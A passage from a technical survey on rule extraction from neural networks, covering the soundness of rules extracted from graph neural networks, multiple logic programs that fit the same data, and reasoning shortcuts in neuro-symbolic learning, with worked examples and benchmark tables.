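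If the grandparent rule is sound for such a network, then given the parent facts in the family tree, the network must also predict that X is Y's grandparent whenever X has any grandchild and Y has any grandparent. Three people in the tree have grandchildren and seven have grandparents, so the network predicts at least 21 pairs, of which only seven are correct. For example, it wrongly predicts that c is the grandmother of her brother, b.

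Training does little to discourage such mistakes. Morris and colleagues create negative examples by keeping a true pair and changing the relation, because this gave better results on standard benchmarks than changing the individuals. The network therefore learns which relation fits a linked pair, but its training data includes few examples of pairs that should have no link.

### Averages that dilute a rule

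A network that averages over neighbours can fail the soundness test even if its predictions are perfect. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, trained five such networks, again without negative weights, on the symmetry dataset. Test accuracy was 100 per cent, but the networks had an average of 0.4 sound rules each, or two in total, even though simple rules had been planted in the data. An earlier study had found every planted rule in this dataset to be sound for networks that add up their neighbours instead.

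Adding enough zeros to an average can bring it below any positive threshold. Suppose a network predicts a fact about a person if the average over their contacts is at least 0.5, where a contact counts as 1 if infected and 0 if not. A person whose only contact is infected has an average of 1, so the network predicts the fact. If we add two healthy contacts, the average falls to 1/3 and the network no longer predicts it. The rule "predict the fact if some contact is infected" is therefore unsound for this network.

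Morris and Horrocks prove that, within a broad class of rules, the sound ones for such a network reduce to very simple rules. These can check what is true of the individual itself and whether it has any neighbour of a given kind, but not what the neighbour is like. To predict links, the networks treat each ordered pair of individuals as a single node, so a sound rule can only combine facts about the same pair in the same order. This allows hierarchy rules but excludes symmetry rules, which infer a fact about (Y,X) from a fact about (X,Y).

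The network satisfied the symmetry rules exactly on data like the training data but violates them on some datasets that an adversary could construct, so whether it recovered the rules depends on the test.

Some of the sound rules are absurd. On LUBM, a dataset about universities, the networks had on average two sound rules with an empty body, which apply to everything. One was that everything is a publication. On another dataset, FB237v1, the networks had 29 such rules on average. Accuracy on LUBM was still 91.5 per cent, so hardly anyone would have suspected a problem from the score alone.

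The publication rule holds for these networks because they collect information along incoming links, and publications in LUBM have none. To recognise a publication, a network must therefore give a high score to a node with no incoming information. Barring negative weights makes rules easy to prove, but it also means that further facts can't reduce this score, so every other node gets a high score too.

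### Tests that would settle the question

The success rates for ∂ILP come from 200 starts, but they apply to the weighted model. ANDRE's rules are compared with the planted clauses, meaning those that generated the data, but no success rate is given. The graph-network studies include proofs but no printed program to run. A common benchmark would need to train each method from many random starts on the same planted data, print a program every time, and run that program on much larger inputs. The results should include the training loss of every failed run and the number of printed rules that were not planted.

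The benchmark should also vary how often each planted rule applies. If larger models behave like the one-weight problem with an L1 penalty, extraction should recover common rules almost every time and rare ones almost never, and the frequency separating the two groups should change with λ. Recovering rare rules under a strong penalty would be evidence against the view that the objective needs to change.

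A harder test is to generate data from rules that the method can't express, such as a rule that requires two separate contacts when the learner's clauses can't count. Real data may well contain such rules. A trustworthy method would keep a visible error or return no program. If it instead converged to near-discrete weights and printed a short but wrong program, neither low entropy nor readable clauses could be evidence that the rules are right.

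## Do the data single out one intended program?

Even if a model has no residual error and converts to clauses without any loss, the clauses may not be the intended ones, because many programs can fit the same data perfectly. Sometimes the programs differ only in wording, and sometimes they give the same results on the training data but different results elsewhere. The rules can also be right while the concepts in them don't mean what their names suggest.

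### Two ways to write the same program

A program for ancestors needs two clauses:

```
ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(X,Y)
ancestor(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y)
```

The second clause could also be `ancestor(X,Y) ← ancestor(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)`, which extends the family line at its younger end instead of its older end. Both versions derive the same ancestors from any set of parent facts, so they fit any labels equally well. If a soft model divides its weight equally between them, its entropy is as high as if it had divided its weight equally between a right and a wrong rule. Here the split does no harm, and neither does printing both clauses.

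The two versions are equivalent only if the program starts from parent facts alone. Suppose someone adds ancestor(a,b) from an old record that doesn't name the people in between, along with parent(b,c). The version that extends the younger end derives ancestor(a,c), but the other version doesn't, because it needs a fact that names a as a parent.

### Programs that agree only on the data

Suppose a hospital has seen four kinds of patient:

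| Fever | Exposed to flu | Cough | Has flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, and the data cover only four of them. Each of the other four kinds of patient could have flu or not, so 2⁴ = 16 ways of diagnosing all eight kinds fit the data. For any missing kind, eight of the 16 predict flu and eight don't, so the data give no guidance about the missing kinds without some further assumption.

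A language bias supplies such an assumption. If the program can't use "not", nine of the 16 possibilities remain. If it must also consist of a single clause, three remain:

```
flu(X) ← fever(X)
flu(X) ← exposed(X)
flu(X) ← fever(X), exposed(X)
```

All three clauses have zero error. A penalty on length favours the two shorter ones, even if the longest is correct. Two more patients, one with a fever but no exposure and one with exposure but no fever, would show which clause is correct. If neither has flu, it is the longest.

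The usual objection to templates is that they build in the answer. Suppose either a fever or exposure is enough for flu, so the correct program needs two clauses, but the template allows only one. If the next patient has only a fever and does have flu, `flu(X) ← fever(X)` is the only one of the three single clauses that fits. The learner then appears to have found the answer with no error, although the template excluded the correct program before the learner saw any data. The mistake shows only when a patient with exposure but no fever turns out to have flu.

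In *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026) criticise ∂ILP's templates as a strong bias of this kind. Their own system restricts only the types of predicate a rule may use.

The objection justifies giving a learner less credit for finding a program, but a learner still needs some bias to choose among the 16 possibilities. A fairer test would use a template that also allows some plausible alternatives. If only one program in the template fits, zero error is weak evidence that the program is right.

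### Right rules, wrong concepts

The hospital's records already show who has a fever, but when the input is an image, a network first has to recognise the concepts. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network turns the input into concepts, such as digits, and logical rules then derive the answer from them. The training data usually include the right answers but not the right concepts.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small addition task with handwritten digits from 0 to 3. The training data contain only two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. The network can read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 without changing either answer.

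| Network's reading of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Answer to 0 + 3 | Answer to 1 + 2 | Answer to 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 (intended) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 3, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Eight readings fit the data if every digit must have a different name, and 16 fit if two digits may share a name. Only one reading is intended, and the other seven or 15 are reasoning shortcuts. The addition rule is correct in all of them, so inspecting the rule won't reveal a mistaken reading.

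The same thing can happen in a self-driving car. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) consider the rule that a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. But if an ambulance reuses the network with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency when no pedestrians are present, it may drive into someone.

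A proof that the extracted rules are sound wouldn't prevent this. It could show that the car stops whenever the concept "pedestrian" is true, but not that the concept is true whenever someone is in the road.

### Shortcuts as optima of the loss

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. A shortcut is therefore an optimum of the loss, just like the intended solution, so more training doesn't remove it.

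This also gives a way to count shortcuts. Let α be a map from the true concepts g to the concepts that the network reports. If the rules fix one label for each combination of concepts, α is an optimum when

label(α(g)) = label(g) for every g in the training data

The intended solution is one such map, and all the others are shortcuts. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, work out the number for an unrestricted network that has seen every combination of concepts. If n(y) combinations lead to label y, the number of optimal maps is

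∏ n(y)^n(y), multiplied over all labels y

Suppose a label records whether three bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Each label comes from four combinations of bits, and a network can map each combination to any of the four with the same label and still predict every label correctly. This gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 optimal maps, only one of which is intended. If a network can learn any such map, labels alone can identify the concepts only when each label comes from exactly one combination.

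Marconato, Vergari and their co-authors trace shortcuts to four conditions, each of which also suggests a remedy:

- *The rules.* Rules that give the same label to many combinations of concepts leave room for shortcuts. Training on a second task with the same concepts can rule some of them out.
- *The data.* Missing combinations remove constraints on α. The parity example shows, however, that shortcuts can exist even when nothing is missing.
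- *The training objective.* If the network must also be able to reconstruct its input from the concepts, it can't merge two combinations into one. For the three bits, this reduces the number of optimal maps to 4! × 4! = 576.
- *The architecture.* A network that sees all the bits together can rearrange them in many ways, while one that reads each bit separately has far fewer options.

Architecture can greatly affect how many maps fit the data. Suppose the label is the parity of three bits. If one shared network reads each bit separately, it can copy every bit, flip every bit, or always give the same value. Flipping all three bits changes the parity, and a constant value ignores the input, so only copying, the intended map, fits the labels. If a separate network reads each bit, four maps fit, because flipping any two bits preserves the parity.

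Marconato and colleagues tested this by training 30 nearly optimal models with each of three systems. DeepProbLog combines a network with probabilistic logic, Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth, and Semantic Loss adds a penalty for breaking the rules. On parity, every model learned a shortcut. On the addition of two digits, between 83 and 100 per cent did, even though the training data included every pair. When each predicted concept could depend on only one true concept, no model learned a shortcut on either task. For addition, this is because the data included pairs of equal digits. If one network reads both images, it can get 1 + 1 = 2 right only by reading a 1 correctly.

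In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues connect this work with results from statistical learning theory. They conclude that in many tasks the labels contain too little information to determine the concepts, and that changing how networks are combined with logic won't solve the problem on its own.

### Shortcuts as symmetries

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat the search for shortcuts as a constraint problem. Each symbol the network sees is a variable, each concept is a possible value, and the training labels are the constraints. A shortcut is any solution other than the intended one. Many shortcuts come from symmetries, which are ways to swap concepts without violating any constraint.

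If swapping two concepts turns one solution into another, the task has a shortcut. Testing every pair this way can still miss shortcuts. Suppose a task has three symbols, and its only constraints are that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, counting 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit. Swapping any two values breaks a constraint, but there are two shortcuts because all three values can rotate together.

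Here the label of a single symbol determines the other two. The addition task needs two labels because its two sums share no digits. Once the network learns which image is a 0, two of the eight readings remain, and learning which is a 1 leaves only the intended reading. In general, with k shortcuts and r possible answers to each question, finding the intended solution takes at least log(k + 1)/log r questions, rounded up. Asking about every symbol on which the solutions disagree is always enough.

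Shortcuts can be hard to find in the worst case. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has none is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify once found, but no known method can always confirm quickly that none exists. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Choosing the fewest extra labels from a list of candidates to rule out shortcuts is NP-hard.

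Their search took less than a second on each of eight benchmarks, though it stopped after finding 10,000 solutions. When it found a shortcut, a repair procedure added the correct label for one concept that the shortcut got wrong, then searched again. The table covers six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Symbols | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if no two symbols share a concept | Labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
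| MNIST-Half (sums) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math (arithmetic) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (visual patterns) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

Requiring a different concept for every symbol is another language bias, and on the arithmetic tasks it removes nearly all the ambiguity. It suits digits better than driving, where a concept such as "obstacle" may cover several things. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the repair supplied a label for every symbol, so it gave the network the whole answer. (For these tasks and SDD-OIA, the constraints came from only a few artificial examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.)

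Takemura and colleagues say the failure on SDD-OIA is consistent with the hardness of finding a minimal repair. But each step of their procedure fixes a symbol that was still open, so it should never need more than 21 steps. An error in the implementation or the encoding seems a more likely cause.

### What the remedies achieve

Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies with F1 scores for the concepts and the final labels. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The network can exchange even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right. Reading each digit separately doesn't prevent this, and without other remedies the concept F1 score was at most 0.3 out of 100 for all three systems.

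They then tried reconstruction, labels for some concepts, and an entropy term. Unlike ANDRE's entropy penalty, this term favours using all the digits equally often across the dataset. None of the three remedies alone raised DeepProbLog's concept score above 0.1, but together they raised it to 96.2. Semantic Loss's concept score did not exceed 61.5 with any combination, although its label score stayed above 99.

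Adding a second task helped more consistently. On a small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog had a concept score of 0 when it learned only sums, 37.6 when it learned only products, and 99.8 when it learned both. The other two systems also scored above 98 when they learned both tasks.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, try to prevent shortcuts by changing how the rules guide the network. They store the rules in a matrix whose columns each stand for one fact or its negation, and combine the conditions in a rule body with the Łukasiewicz version of "and". If the network breaks a constraint, an extra fact that should stay false becomes true, and the loss rises. Each output of the network corresponds to one fact, so the gradient passes directly from the broken constraint to the output that caused it.

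They tested the method on MNIST-Half, which starts with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The table gives the accuracy of the digit readings as more sums were added. It includes two versions of NeurASP, which connects a network to an answer set solver.

| System | 4 sums | 5 sums (adds 0 + 2) | 7 sums (also adds 0 + 3 and 0 + 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
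| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, ordinary arithmetic | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Five sums are enough to leave only one reading, although Takemura and Inoue attribute the gains to extra sums gradually eliminating wrong ones. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 fixes 0, so 0 + 2 = 2 fixes 2, and the remaining sums then fix 1, 3 and 4. The errors that remain after the fifth sum must come from training, which can fail to find the answer even when the data determine it. DeepProbLog's 0.2 per cent is far worse than guessing, so it probably comes from something in the set-up.

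The listed pairs may reveal part of the answer. In both the matrix method and the NeurASP version with listed pairs, the rule for a total of 5 mentions only a 2 followed by a 3, although 1 and 4 also add up to 5. Such a rule comes close to labelling the digits. With five sums, NeurASP was 56 points more accurate using the listed pairs than using ordinary arithmetic.

Another experiment left all images of the digit 6 unlabelled and provided only a rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning what a 6 looks like if it never recognises a 9 in a rotated image. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and Semantic Loss all recognised 0 per cent of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3 per cent, and DeepStochLog, which uses probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7 per cent. When 9 was the unlabelled digit, the matrix method recognised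 65.6 per cent, compared with 96.2 per cent for DeepStochLog. Takemura and Inoue caution that they tested the method only on digit tasks, with rules that contain no variables.

### Learning the concepts without labels

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it weakens the claim that a system learned its rules from raw data. If a network has already learned to recognise digits from labelled images, the rule learner is given the right concepts and doesn't have to learn them. Gao and colleagues call this explicit label leakage and note that earlier systems, including ∂ILP, relied on such pre-trained networks.

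Their own system, NeurRL, tries to avoid it by inventing the concepts:

1. It cuts each sequence, such as a heart recording, into short overlapping pieces.
2. It compresses the pieces and sorts them into clusters of similar shape, without labels for the shapes.
3. It divides the sequence into regions and records which shapes occur in each.
4. It learns rules that predict the class of the whole sequence from these shapes and regions.

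The system trains the clusters and rules together, using only the class of each sequence as a label. One rule for heart recordings has the form

```
positive ← pattern2(X), region1(X), pattern1(Y), region2(Y)
```

Gao and colleagues looked at the matching pieces and interpreted this rule as a fall in the signal followed by a rise. The rule was right for 83 per cent of the recordings it applied to and covered 89 per cent of the positive ones.

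Across 13 datasets, the network averaged 89.1 per cent accuracy and the extracted rules averaged 84.2 per cent. The figure for the rules may be too high, because Gao and colleagues measured each rule's precision on the test data and kept the rules that did well.

NeurRL avoids shortcuts in one sense, since pattern2 has no intended meaning for the method to get wrong. But a person has to supply a meaning afterwards, and nothing guarantees that all the pieces in a cluster share it. NeurRL also doesn't yet produce rules about whole objects. For images of handwritten digits, its rules refer to small groups of pixels, and Gao and colleagues leave rules about whole digits to future work.

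### What residual error can reveal

Residual error can be a useful sign that the template is too narrow to include the right program. In the flu example, a single clause can't fit both patients who have flu from exposure alone and those who have it with only a fever, so some error remains however long training continues.

A penalty can hide this sign. Like MaxSynth's objective in the game task, it may favour a shorter program that gets a few cases wrong, and those errors could be mistaken for a normal effect of regularisation. If the errors all involve the same kind of patient, the program probably lacks a condition or a clause, whereas random labelling mistakes would be spread across all kinds of patient.

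Residual error doesn't show whether a network has swapped two digits. Suppose a network reads each 1 and each 2 correctly with probability p, swaps them otherwise, and reads the two images independently. It gives the right answer to 1 + 2 with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, so training pushes p away from 0.5. But it is 0.82 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, so the error is the same whether the network reads most of the digits correctly or swaps most of them.

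On real data, a model that learns the intended concepts better can even have a higher error. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on driving scenes, adding concept labels raised its concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score for driving actions from 71.4 to 68.2. Choosing between the two models by driving score would therefore select the one with worse concepts. Poor labels may explain part of the loss, since the concepts needed for turning left were often marked absent when they were present.

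### What would settle a given case

The most useful extra example for choosing between two programs is an input on which they give different answers. More examples of the kinds already in the data don't help. Finding such an input requires a list of rival programs, which a search can provide if the template is small.

For the four handwritten digits, no single extra sum rules out every shortcut, but two can, such as 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2. A second task on the same pairs can rule out every shortcut only if its result depends on the order of the digits. Multiplication leaves four of the eight readings, because 1 × 2 and 2 × 1 are equal. Subtraction leaves only the intended reading, because 2 − 1 and 1 − 2 are different.

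The number of concept labels a solution requires can depend heavily on the architecture. In the parity task, an unrestricted network needs labels for all eight combinations of bits, or for six if it also has to reconstruct its input. A single network that reads each bit separately needs no concept labels.

No number of ordinary "stop" and "go" labels would teach the car to tell pedestrians from red lights, because it must stop for both. The designers would have to label pedestrians and red lights in some of the images, or add emergency scenes, in which an ambulance may pass a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.
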